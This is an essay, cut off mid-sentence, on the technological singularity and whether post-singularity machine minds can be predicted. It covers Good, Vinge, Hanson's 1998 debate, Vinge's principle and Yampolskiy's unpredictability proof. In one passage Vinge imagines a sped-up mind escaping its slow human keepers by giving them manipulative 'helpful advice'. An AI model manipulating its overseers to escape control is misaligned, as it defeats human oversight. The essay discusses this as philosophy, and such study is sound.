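# The technological singularity, and whether the machine civilisations that might follow it can be predicted

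## What the word singularity means and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which minds more capable than human ones come to drive events. Such minds might be computer programs, networks that join people and machines, or people with altered brains, though most writing on the subject concerns artificial intelligence. Many of those who expect a singularity also believe that nobody can know what would follow it. That is a separate belief, but the word has been used for both, and Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), counted nine meanings in the literature. It is simpler to use the word only for the arrival of greater-than-human minds, and to leave open whether anyone can predict what those minds, or the machines they build, will do.

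### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word seems to have entered the subject through an obituary. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computers, died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote a long tribute to him. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in the form we know. Ulam gives no date and no mechanism, and there is no thinking machine in the passage. Just before it he reports von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science and fill their minds with entirely different things. So what changes, in this first version, is human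 life, and humans are still the ones living it. (Ulam leaves it unclear which of the two men chose the word. "Essential singularity" is also a term in complex analysis, for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value instead of settling down or running off to infinity. Two mathematicians would have known that.)

Machines come in with I. J. Good, a British mathematician with posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), began with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine, which he defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. A machine that surpasses people at all of them therefore surpasses people at designing machines, and can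 make a better one than they could, which can make a better one again. Good named the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, he thought, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and he considered it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. (The idea was a little older than the publication: flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post, reproduces a note in which Good traces the text to talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963.)

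Good's argument supports the first step better than it supports the explosion. A machine that is better than people at design will design something better than people can. Whether each generation then arrives sooner than the last, or improves by as much, depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and his two premises don't establish that.

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, connected the word "singularity" with machines. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity", and Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* identifies that piece as the first use of the term in its current technological sense. In the published conversation *Max More and Ray Kurzweil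 on the Singularity*, More credits Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* with popularising the term.

Later writers most often cite *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper Vinge gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years after the column. In it he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good had written about a machine, but Vinge described four possible routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain.

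He also explicitly distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to be still thinking of normal progress. For Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence", and without it he foresaw only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb. This difference matters for prediction. If technology merely speeds up, the change still happens to human beings, and historians and psychologists know something about them. Vinge's version removes that basis for prediction. He wrote that Good's machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Because such superhuman minds would be doing the inventing, he held that our present models of the future would have to be discarded.

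### Two borrowed images

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving, and the plainest case is a quantity that runs off to infinity. Ordinary exponential growth never does this at any finite date. Sandberg discusses a simple law for the growth of knowledge,

X′ = g·X^φ

where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps people to produce more. If φ is exactly 1 the growth is exponential, and X is finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a definite moment. Suppose two stocks of knowledge both start at X = 1 with g = 0.01 a year, one with φ = 1 and one with φ = 2. After 50 years the first has reached 1.65 and the second 2, which hardly looks like a different kind of future. After 90 years they stand at 2.46 and 10, after 99 years at 2.69 and 100, and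 at year 100 the second has no value at all.

Ordinary assumptions can produce the second curve. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg reviews, technology grows at a rate proportional to the population multiplied by existing technology, since more people have more ideas and new ideas build on old ones. Technology in turn determines how many people the world can support at subsistence. Together, these assumptions make the population grow at a rate proportional to its own square, which is the case φ = 2.

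Almost nobody expects a real infinity. Sandberg, following earlier work on such models, treats the infinity as a warning that the model will soon stop applying and that some abrupt change of regime is coming. Vinge similarly said in a 1998 reply to critics that he did not claim anything would become infinite. He explained the word as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. In this sense, a singularity makes it unreliable to extend an old curve past it, but some new rule might hold afterwards, and people might even work it out beforehand.

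Vinge (2005), in slides for a talk on the future of software, gave the mathematical analogy and then the gloomier one from physics. He explained the physical analogy by saying that what comes after the singularity is intrinsically less knowable than earlier technological advances were. The popular version of this analogy uses a black hole. A black hole has an event horizon, a boundary from within which no signal can reach an observer outside. According to general relativity, the singularity itself is at the centre, where the equations break down.

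People often run the two together. When the *FAI FAQ draft*, a set of questions and answers about making AI safe, did so, readers objected. One pointed out that physics works perfectly well at the horizon and can predict what happens to an object crossing it, and that the theory fails only at or near the singularity. Another noted that Vinge's 1993 paper mentions neither black holes nor event horizons. (It does have an "opaque wall across the future", which Vinge thought science-fiction writers had been the first to run into.)

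The complaint points to a real difference. The laws of physics hold at the horizon, which only blocks the view, but they break down at the singularity. Neither closely resembles what worried Vinge. Superhuman minds might be visible to us, send signals and obey known physics, and we still could not understand what they were doing. That is a claim about the observer's intelligence, and it needs its own argument because the comparison with a black hole doesn't support it.

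### Three schools

By the 2000s, people used the word for several rival ideas. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI who had taken part in these arguments for about a decade, divided the discussion into three schools and stated a modest core claim and a strong one for each.

The accelerating change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, argues that technology helps people develop more technology, so change speeds up and the next few decades will bring more of it than the last few. In the strong form of this view, technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when particular technologies, including AI, will arrive. According to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss these ideas, Kurzweil predicts the singularity for 2045.

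Vinge's event horizon school argues that human brains have produced all technological and social progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything we know. The strong form, called the event horizon thesis, is that nobody less intelligent than a superhuman mind can know what it would do, so the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable.

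Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, and that technology which improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. For the strong claim, Yudkowsky compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction. Whether the loop keeps growing depends on how many further improvements each improvement causes on average. If the number is 0.9, a single improvement leads to an average total of ten, counting the first, and then the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the improvements keep multiplying until they reach a physical limit. Yudkowsky's strong claim is that the number is above 1 and that superintelligence (a mind far beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) arrives before the process reaches its limits.

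Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict what computers will be like in 2099. If superhuman minds appear before then, the forecaster is claiming to predict what they will do, which is impossible under the event horizon thesis. The forecaster is also assuming that those minds will improve chips at the pace human engineers did, whereas on the strong explosion view progress would speed up to the timescale of transistors and far outpace the old curve. The strong explosion view also conflicts with the event horizon thesis, because anyone who predicts a rapid climb to superintelligence that ends only near physical limits is predicting something about a period that is supposed to be absolutely unpredictable.

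Yudkowsky was annoyed at how often people mixed together Kurzweil's date, Good's feedback loop and Vinge's event horizon. He also held that the event horizon thesis was the original meaning of the word, which is only partly right. Unpredictability was part of the meaning from the start, but Vinge's 1993 paper treats superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity and the failure of our models as a consequence.

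### Bostrom's three claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had drawn a similar distinction nine years earlier, and his is more useful for the question of prediction. He was one of thirteen people who commented on Vinge's idea in a debate organised by the economist Robin Hanson, who had invited 34 (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Bostrom found that the word "singularity" covered three distinct claims: that technological progress becomes extremely fast (verticality), that minds far beyond ours come into existence (superintelligence), and that past a certain point we can know next to nothing about the future (unpredictability). He stressed that the last claim is a strong one, because it means that such knowledge is impossible to get, not just that we have little of it.

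Vinge appeared to believe all three claims, but Verticality and Superintelligence can be true while Unpredictability is false. Suppose that somebody builds a superintelligence, that technology then advances further in a few months than it had in the previous century, and that the new civilisation spreads through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom expected such a sphere in 1998. If it comes about, a human will have correctly predicted something important about the world after the singularity, and Unpredictability will have failed. Bostrom called it a purely verbal question whether we should then say that there was a singularity and Vinge misjudged its nature, or that there was none. He also thought that belief in Unpredictability did practical harm, because people who think they can't foresee any consequences of their present actions have no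 reason to try to make the singularity go well.

Vinge replied that Verticality was a plausible side effect of superintelligence, and argued by analogy. Humans can try things out in their heads several orders of magnitude faster than natural selection can try out designs in the world. Machines that run such trials faster than brains should bring a similar jump. Hanson, unpersuaded, took this to mean that progress speeds up with processor speed. He asked what measure of progress Vinge had in mind, and saw immediate problems if it was an ordinary economic one such as growth in world product.

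Vinge conceded more on unpredictability. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence could plausibly arise if technical progress continues for another few years, and it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he noted that Vinge still liked to use the word.

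### What one might try to predict

"Less understandable" is hard to assess until we specify what we would fail to understand. Someone who asks what a machine civilisation will do could mean any of five things.

1. Single actions. Which square will the chess program move its bishop to? Which asteroid will the machines mine first?
2. Outcomes, meaning the states of affairs that the actions bring about: who wins the game, or whether the machines get their metal.
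3. Final goals, which are what an agent wants for its own sake. (It may want many other things only as means, and these are its instrumental goals.)
4. Large-scale physical effects, such as how much energy a civilisation uses, how much waste heat it gives off and how fast it spreads.
5. Culture, which for machines means the conventions, skills and ideas that they pass on to one another and to later machines.

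Success with one of these need not carry over to the rest. A person who barely knows the rules of chess can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner but have no idea how the game will open. An astronomer might measure the waste heat of a distant civilisation without learning what anyone there wants. Even if we knew an agent's final goals completely, much of its culture would remain unpredictable, because several conventions often serve a goal equally well. Driving on the left, as in Britain, prevents crashes as well as driving on the right, as in France. Bostrom's sphere is a forecast about physical effects, and it would count against the view that nothing can be foreseen, but it does not predict how the machines inside the sphere would deal with one another.

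Prediction also depends on who built the machines. If people did, a forecaster can at least study the people. Non-human builders may be alien organisms that evolved on another planet, or earlier machines, as when one AI designs the next. AI systems already do some of the work of building their successors. The chain of builders behind a machine is its lineage. If a lineage began with humans, a forecaster knows something about how it started, however long it grows, including the languages and records the first machines learned from and their makers' purposes. The forecaster can then ask how much of that survives each step. With an alien lineage, the forecaster knows neither the organisms nor what they wanted. A lineage can also include both kinds of non-human builder, since machines that aliens built might have spent a very long time building machines of their own.

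## The view that the future beyond is unknowable

In March 1966 the magazine *Analog* published "Bookworm, Run!", an early story by Vernor Vinge about a chimpanzee with a computer linked to its brain. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. He once tried something similar, but John W. Campbell, the magazine's editor, rejected it. Vinge later recalled that Campbell's letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

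A human author can write about a chimpanzee whose intelligence has been raised to roughly human level. Writing about a person whose intelligence has been raised by the same amount is harder, because the author would have to supply thoughts he can't have. Vinge believed that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out specifically what technology may do, had all begun to run into this difficulty. They could once set their most extravagant fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they met an "opaque wall" in the near future, and even an interplanetary empire seemed to lie beyond it. Vinge explained to his critics that he avoided the problem in his own fiction by inventing the Slow Zone, a part of his universe where technical progress levels off after a few hundred years and the characters stay human enough to write about.

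Still, a forecaster doesn't have to show a world from the inside, as a novelist does. Damien Sullivan made this distinction in one of the emails collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He imagined people dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities", which no storyteller could portray, while an economist recorded only a modest rise in national product. Bostrom similarly argued that we might know that some future civilisation had arranged all its matter to produce as much pleasure as possible, yet have no idea what the pleasure felt like. He counted that as a real kind of incomprehensibility, but one that still lets us predict a good deal of behaviour. So Campbell may have been right about the story, and the future could still be partly foreseeable. Vinge needed a further argument, and he looked for it in the nature of the minds themselves.

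### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that merely runs faster. To show how powerful even this would be, he asked his readers to imagine being shut in a house, with only a narrow channel of information to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that rate a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Over some years of thought, Vinge argued, the prisoner would surely find "helpful advice" to give them that happened to bring about an escape. (He also guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks is more than 57,000 years on the inside.)

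Vinge's prisoner is still partly predictable. Readers follow the example because they would want to get out too, and even without knowing what the advice will be, they can predict that the prisoner will probably escape. Human psychology applies to a weakly superhuman mind, at least until tens of thousands of years alone have changed that mind.

"Strong superhumanity" is a difference in the kind of mind, and Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would ever add up to one human insight. He plainly expected the answer to be no, although he allowed that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence dealt with the weak kind, and thought that our best guesses about the world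 after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

The case for unknowability therefore depends on strong superhumanity, which some routes to the singularity might not produce. One such route is uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer. Vinge wrote in September 1998 that the most conservative form of uploading would give only weak superhumanity. The uploaded people would look superhuman from outside but would not become much greater within themselves.

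The philosopher Max More turned Vinge's dog example against him. A very fast dog still can't play chess or solve differential equations, so by the same reasoning a very fast human-level machine doesn't automatically become something higher. He thought that further step might take years, decades or even centuries. Vinge could accept this objection about timing and still claim that strongly superhuman minds would baffle us once they existed. A more serious weakness of the dog example is that it shows a difference in kind between dogs and people but can't show that there is another above people. Hanson denied that there is, on the grounds that human thought is already general.

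### Selves that can be copied, merged and resized

In describing what would be strange about strongly superhuman minds, Vinge wrote more about their boundaries than their cleverness. Human speech and writing carry very little compared with what goes on inside a head, so it is usually obvious where one mind ends and the next begins. Vinge expected these minds to communicate at many different rates, some far higher than human ones. They could copy parts of themselves and merge those parts with others. A self could grow to work on a large problem and shrink for a small one.

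He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", since that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds that can share little information with each other. He doesn't explain why, but an ordinary promise illustrates the problem. Suppose a mind makes a promise and then splits into three, one of which merges with a mind that had promised the opposite. It isn't clear which of the resulting minds is bound by either promise, or who is to blame if nobody keeps it. Much forecasting also depends on fixed individuals. An economist usually starts with a list of agents and what each of them wants, and here the list would keep changing.

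Vinge thought the future would be strange even if everything went well and people became immortal. A mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To live indefinitely it would have to grow, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had grown enough, with the soul it started as. He later compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. The child can be called an enhanced embryo, but that description leaves out nearly everything of interest.

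Vinge had a surprisingly definite picture of this unknowable world. He thought some notions of ethics would apply in it, and saw a hint of them in a rule he remembered from I. J. Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He also attached a short essay from 1996 to his replies to the critics, introducing it as one "possible flavor of unknowability", with a "[sic]" and a smiley. The essay starts with bacteria, which pass genetic material between very different types, so that the losers of a competition often contribute to later solutions. It then turns to corporations, which grow and shrink, and whose knowledge often outlives them when they fail. Finally, Vinge imagines a worldwide network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, in which competition works more like sharing. Very large minds form to work on an extremely complex problem, then break up into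 "smaller souls", perhaps only human-sized, for other tasks.

The claim that superhuman minds would lack firm boundaries is a forecast about how machines would live together, which is among the hardest things to predict. If it is correct, we already know something important about the world after the singularity. This reason for finding the minds unintelligible also depends on the forecast, and disappears if they have firm boundaries. Vinge conceded to Hanson that several of his own points depended on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like, especially analogies with distributed computer systems, and he apologised for it.

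### Goldfish and insects

The argument that people repeat most often is simpler. It rests on an analogy Vinge liked to use, "Mark Twain and the goldfish", and More quotes him on it in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. If a time machine brought Twain to the present, somebody could explain modern technology to him and he would soon get used to it, but no explanation would help a goldfish. Vinge's point was that superhuman minds would put us in the goldfish's position, whereas all earlier technological change had put people at worst in Twain's. The argument has roughly the following steps.

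1. A goldfish can't understand human affairs, however long it has and however patiently somebody explains them.
2. Strongly superhuman minds will stand to humans as humans stand to goldfish.
3. After the singularity those minds will drive events.
4. Nobody can predict events without understanding the minds that drive them.
5. Therefore humans can't predict what happens after the singularity.

The first premise is safe to accept. The second restates the dog example and has the same weakness. The third is part of what the word "singularity" means. The fourth usually goes unstated, and Hal Finney, a regular contributor to the Extropians, an email list for futurists, challenged it.

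Finney (1998) discussed insects instead of goldfish. In this version of the analogy, a posthuman will be to a human as a human is to an insect, which has no hope of understanding human society. Finney pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything and may be nature's robots, so their failure to understand people tells us little. The analogy has to use something insects do have, such as instincts. These embody a fairly detailed working model of the world, which lets a butterfly find flowers and avoid predators. The useful comparison is whether that model also works when applied to humans, at its own level of detail.

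Finney answered that it works reasonably well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, some of whom would have tried to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches thrive around us, often to our detriment, without understanding the richness of human life. By analogy, we might draw some simple conclusions about how superhuman minds will behave without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

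This weakens the fourth premise enough that the conclusion no longer follows, but it offers humans little reassurance. A butterfly's instincts help it cope with a person holding a net but don't warn it that a farmer is about to plough the meadow, which matters much more to the butterfly. Finney measured success by what the insect's model covers, but more things than that affect its survival. Natural selection also shaped those instincts over an enormous number of generations, mostly by killing the insects that had worse ones. Humans meeting superhuman minds for the first time would have had no such preparation. Cockroaches are also an example that favours Finney's argument, since we notice the species that have done well around us.

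The examples of Twain and the butterfly suggest that Vinge's argument conflates understanding with prediction. Twain could have understood our technology if somebody had explained it to him, but he couldn't have predicted it in 1900. The butterfly can't understand people, yet it predicts one thing about them quite reliably. Even if superhuman minds will be beyond our understanding, it remains an open question how much we can predict about them.

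### What "unknowable" was supposed to mean

In the summer before Hanson's debate, someone writing to the Extropians list as Dan C. stated the strict version of this view clearly. He held that it was impossible to assign a probability to any physically possible action that a superintelligence might choose. Hanson (1998), replying in an email headed *The Singularity*, said that Dan probably couldn't think of a reasonable way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, though other people could. He asked whether Dan was claiming more than that he personally hadn't yet thought of a method. Dan answered that for the black hole he could look in the literature or ask an expert. That is a fair reply, because there are no experts on superintelligences, but it shows only that the knowledge is missing, not that nobody can ever get it, as the strict version claims.

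Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist who took part in the September debate, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He observed that predicting usually means judging some futures more likely than others, rather than being certain. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be sure who would win, but anyone who had followed the campaign could say that Bill Clinton was much more likely to win than Bob Dole. Nielsen therefore thought it ridiculous to say that we can make no useful predictions about a world run by machines. One could at least start by excluding some possibilities, such as those that physics forbids.

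Nielsen's standard is very low. It is hard even to describe a state of mind that fails it, because equal probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If the options are that humans survive or that they don't, each gets a half. If survival is then divided into living as equals and living as pets, each of the three options gets a third, and the probability of survival rises to two-thirds although nobody has learned anything. Literal unpredictability, in Nielsen's sense, is therefore close to incoherent, but a forecaster who meets his standard may still know almost nothing useful. Nielsen himself wasn't sure that one could say much about more interesting cases, such as how social, political and economic institutions would evolve, given how badly people forecast them even in their own society.

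Hanson objected to the image of a wall. He saw no sharp horizon, only a view that "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", though he accepted that new kinds of mind might thicken the fog somewhat. The difference matters because people have a reason to try to predict the future if they can still make out its broad outlines, which a wall would hide. Hanson added that Vinge had used present-day concepts of mind to work out how different future minds might be, which would be surprising if those concepts were useless beyond the singularity.

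Several participants worried more about how the word affected people's thinking. Anders Sandberg had distinguished three ideas of the singularity, as a transformation into something completely different and unknowable, as a point at which progress begins to slow down, and as a date past which we can't predict much. He called the first the most dangerous because discussions of it tend to end with someone saying that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, much as believers end an inquiry by invoking the will of God. Hanson made the complaint directly to Vinge, calling "unknowable" a mental block that kept many intelligent people from thinking past a certain point. He said that some of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for trying, and asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Bostrom also used the phrase "mental block".

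### Whether anyone could still steer

Bostrom's practical worry, that believers in Unpredictability have no reason to steer, applies only to people who hold the belief in full. The standard theory of decision shows how strong it has to be. The expected value of an action *a* is

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) · V(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, V(o) is how good each outcome is, and P(o | a) is its probability if one does *a*. If every outcome is exactly as likely whether a laboratory is careful or reckless, the two policies have the same expected value, and it makes no difference how good or bad the outcomes are. Ordinary uncertainty doesn't have this effect. Suppose there are only two outcomes, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing, and that care raises the chance of the good one from 50 to 55 per cent. Nobody can say which will happen, but care is worth 55 and recklessness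 50. Planning becomes pointless only if we can't tell even in which direction our actions shift the odds.

This argument is about the effects of holding the belief. A belief can be discouraging and true, so the argument doesn't show that Unpredictability is false. It does show that very few people hold the belief in its strict form, and that Vinge did not. In the abstract of his 1993 paper, he asks whether people can guide events so as to survive. Later in the paper he compares the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and says that we set the initial conditions and can make some outcomes less hostile than others. He adds that it may not be clear what the right nudge is, which would be an odd worry for somebody who thought we could foresee nothing.

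### What Vinge kept

Vinge remarked in his replies that people had usually attacked him for believing in human-level machines, but that this group mostly attacked his claim about unknowability. The mild version of that claim is that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", and he still found this "very credible". He also kept some sympathy for the strong version, but only as an intuition. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level thought could understand higher levels at least in a general way, perhaps slowly, and Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this.

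He had been moving towards Hanson's view for five or ten years. Much of what a human mind does happens outside awareness, and he thought the same might be true of a superhuman one. The self-aware part that made the decisions might be no deeper than a person. An immense organisation beneath it could supply it with extraordinarily good intuitions. Such a creature is fairly easy to imagine. Sullivan proposed that it already exists, noting that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 and that a chief executive's decisions rely on far more processing than one brain could do.

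Vinge said that speculating about superhuman minds was fun, and that it would be "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly. He suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star to the Earth, because data could move faster there. He also suggested that humans might not recognise a superhuman mind as a mind, and might take it for another force of nature.

Hanson replied that the mild claim hardly distinguished Vinge from anybody else. Hanson thought most thoughtful people would agree that if our descendants keep improving their technology for another billion years, superhuman machines may well appear and their world will be very hard for us to picture. The timing was radical, since Vinge expected the machines within decades and the transformation within a few years after that, and Hanson wanted arguments for those dates. When Vinge answered the list by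 restating his two points and ranking some scenarios by likelihood, Hanson gave up with "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that Vinge's singularity meant only that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

That criticism seems a little harsh, because Vinge's last contribution to the exchange makes a specific claim. Another member of the list, Michael Lorrey, had argued that the singularity is a horizon that nobody ever reaches, since people who approach it grow more intelligent and see further. Vinge agreed that it would look like a horizon to anyone who became superhuman along the way. But he wrote that, although the human mind had been flexible enough to absorb every earlier change, this one would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. The mild claim is therefore that people who stay as they are won't be able to understand the new world, even after it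 has arrived and its inhabitants have tried to explain it. Nobody could have said that of electricity, so the claim is distinctive as a claim about understanding, and it could turn out to be false.

The view that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable is much weaker as a claim about prediction, since people also forecast the effects of ordinary technology badly. Vinge had once suggested, or thought he might have had a character suggest, that after the singularity any goal that a human can state, and whose success can be objectively measured, would be attainable. Nielsen persuaded him that this went too far by giving examples of things that physics and mathematics rule out. Even so, Vinge had predicted what superhuman minds would achieve while claiming to have no idea how they would do it.

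## The view that actions are hidden but outcomes can be foreseen

People are often sure of a result without knowing how it will come about. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't tell at each junction whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on, yet he was confident before he got into the car that they would reach the airport. He doesn't need to know where in the city the drive begins. The passenger can predict the arrival without predicting the steps that lead to it, whereas an astronomer who wants to forecast the planets' positions precisely has to start from where they are now and work forward step by step.

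In the comments on *Belief in Intelligence* at LessWrong, readers asked whether gravity or a pinball machine shows the same pattern. A ball that bounces unpredictably down a slope also tends to finish at the bottom. One difference is that the ball may get stuck in a hollow, whereas a driver who finds a road closed will take another. The passenger's confidence depends on the friend wanting to reach the airport and being able to deal with obstacles.

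If superhuman minds take control of events, we won't know what they will do next, but we may know what outcome they will reach. These two claims need separate arguments, and people often state the first more strongly than its argument supports.

### Why nobody can name the moves

The claim about actions grew out of Campbell's rejection letter. Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, turns the letter into a rule that a character can't be much smarter than the author. Authors can cheat a little by planting the materials for a solution in an earlier chapter, or by giving the character only puzzles the author has already solved. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. These tricks work well for portraying a faster mind (Vinge's weak superhumanity), but much less well for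 portraying a better one.

Vinge's principle applies the same idea to real agents: in a rich domain, one cannot predict the exact actions of an agent more capable than oneself in that domain. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Suppose you could say, in any position, exactly where Deep Blue would move. Then you could make those moves yourself, and you would play at least as well as Deep Blue. You can't play that well, so you can't predict all the moves. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, anyone who writes a program that plays superhuman chess necessarily gives up the ability to foresee its exact moves unaided. (People who approve a machine that will design its own successor have the same trouble at one remove.)

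AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* says a domain is rich if it has too many possible strategies for us to find the best ones, as in chess, or if we know too little about how it works to set firm bounds on what anyone could achieve in it, as in geopolitics. If people are still discovering better strategies, the domain must be rich. Tic-tac-toe isn't, because most adults who have played a few games know how to avoid losing, and even a superintelligence that kept to the rules couldn't beat them. They still couldn't always predict its next move, because all nine opening squares lead to a draw with best play and it might choose any of them. Failing to predict a move therefore doesn't show that you are outclassed, since the choice may not affect the result.

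### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the principle into a short proof by contradiction. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
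4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
5. So no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.

If "the decisions" means all of them, this argument shows that everyone will get at least one decision wrong, not that every decision will be hidden from everyone. An amateur might correctly predict 39 of Deep Blue's 40 moves in a game but, on the other move, choose one that leaves the queen to be captured. Playing in Deep Blue's place, he would probably have lost, so he is a much weaker player but still an excellent predictor.

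Yampolskiy's wording allows for this amateur. His abstract denies only that anyone can predict a superintelligence's actions "precisely and consistently", and the title of the 2020 journal version refers to predicting "All Actions". He also concedes that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, though he takes his result as a general limit on its accuracy. The proof doesn't put a number on that limit, so 39 out of 40 is compatible with it. A superior player also doesn't have to be superior everywhere. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions in which Stockfish, an engine that can easily beat any human, mistakes a drawn position for a winning one. Someone who knows about such a weakness might predict the engine's mistake.

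Yampolskiy sets no time limit on prediction either. A reader of the Arbital page asked whether we could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its calculations on paper. In theory we could. But if a program examined a hundred million positions before moving, a person who checked one position a second without sleeping would need a little over three years to predict that move. The prediction would be correct but too late to use in the game. So the principle has to be limited to predictors that have roughly as much time as the agent, and it doesn't rule out prediction by someone with far more.

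Running a copy of the program on a faster computer would produce the moves early as well as correctly. The person who did this could make all of Deep Blue's decisions without having become any better at chess, so making the same decisions doesn't always mean being as smart. One could reply that the person and the copy together count as a single player. But that player is superhuman, and there is no longer a contradiction. Arbital avoids the problem by adding "without machine aid", a condition that is missing from Yampolskiy's proof. Outside chess a copy is also harder to use. The position on the board gives Deep Blue nearly everything it needs, whereas the copy of a machine that acts in the world would have to receive the same information as the original and go on receiving it. (Whether one can always work out what a program will do without running it is a separate question about the limits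 of computation.)

A superintelligence might also tell people its plans. If it published a timetable of next month's rocket launches and always kept to it, everyone could predict the launches without becoming any smarter.

The proof shows only that when an agent outplays all people in a rich domain, a person with no machine help, no inside information and no more time than the agent can't predict its every decision. Under those conditions, the person can't write down a superintelligence's whole plan in advance. The proof doesn't establish how often the person will be wrong, or whether they can foresee the outcome.

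### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

An observer who can't tell which move Deep Blue will make can only give each one a probability, and those probabilities don't determine what he expects from the whole game. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position the observer writes down how likely he thinks Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. He therefore has the same beliefs about which move either player would make next in any position, but he expects Deep Blue to play far better.

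The observer has Vingean uncertainty about Deep Blue: he is unsure of its next move but confident of the result it will reach. He has no such confidence in RandomBlue, because the 5 per cent chance he gives a particular move means something different for each machine. For Deep Blue, it expresses his doubt about whether the move is the best one. Deep Blue searches the position and makes the move only if it ranks best. RandomBlue makes the move 5 per cent of the time, whether it is good or bad.

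Suppose, for example, that the program can either make a solid move, which gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning, or sacrifice its queen. The observer thinks the sacrifice is 95 per cent likely to be a blunder that would cut the program's chance of winning to 5 per cent, and 5 per cent likely to be a brilliant move that would raise it to 95 per cent. Deep Blue can distinguish the two and will sacrifice only if the move is brilliant. For simplicity, assume that the same strong player finishes the game whichever program makes this move.

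| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the sacrifice | 5% | 5% |
| Expected chance of winning, before the move | 62% | 57% |
| Chance of winning after the solid move | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of winning after the sacrifice | 95% | 9.5% |

The sacrifice is equally surprising from either program. When Deep Blue makes it, the observer learns that the unlikely brilliant case is the true one, which is bad news if he is the opponent. When RandomBlue makes it, he learns only which way the dice fell. The move is still 95 per cent likely to be a blunder, so the surprise is good news. If V(z) is the chance of winning after a move z, and E stands for the observer's expectation, then

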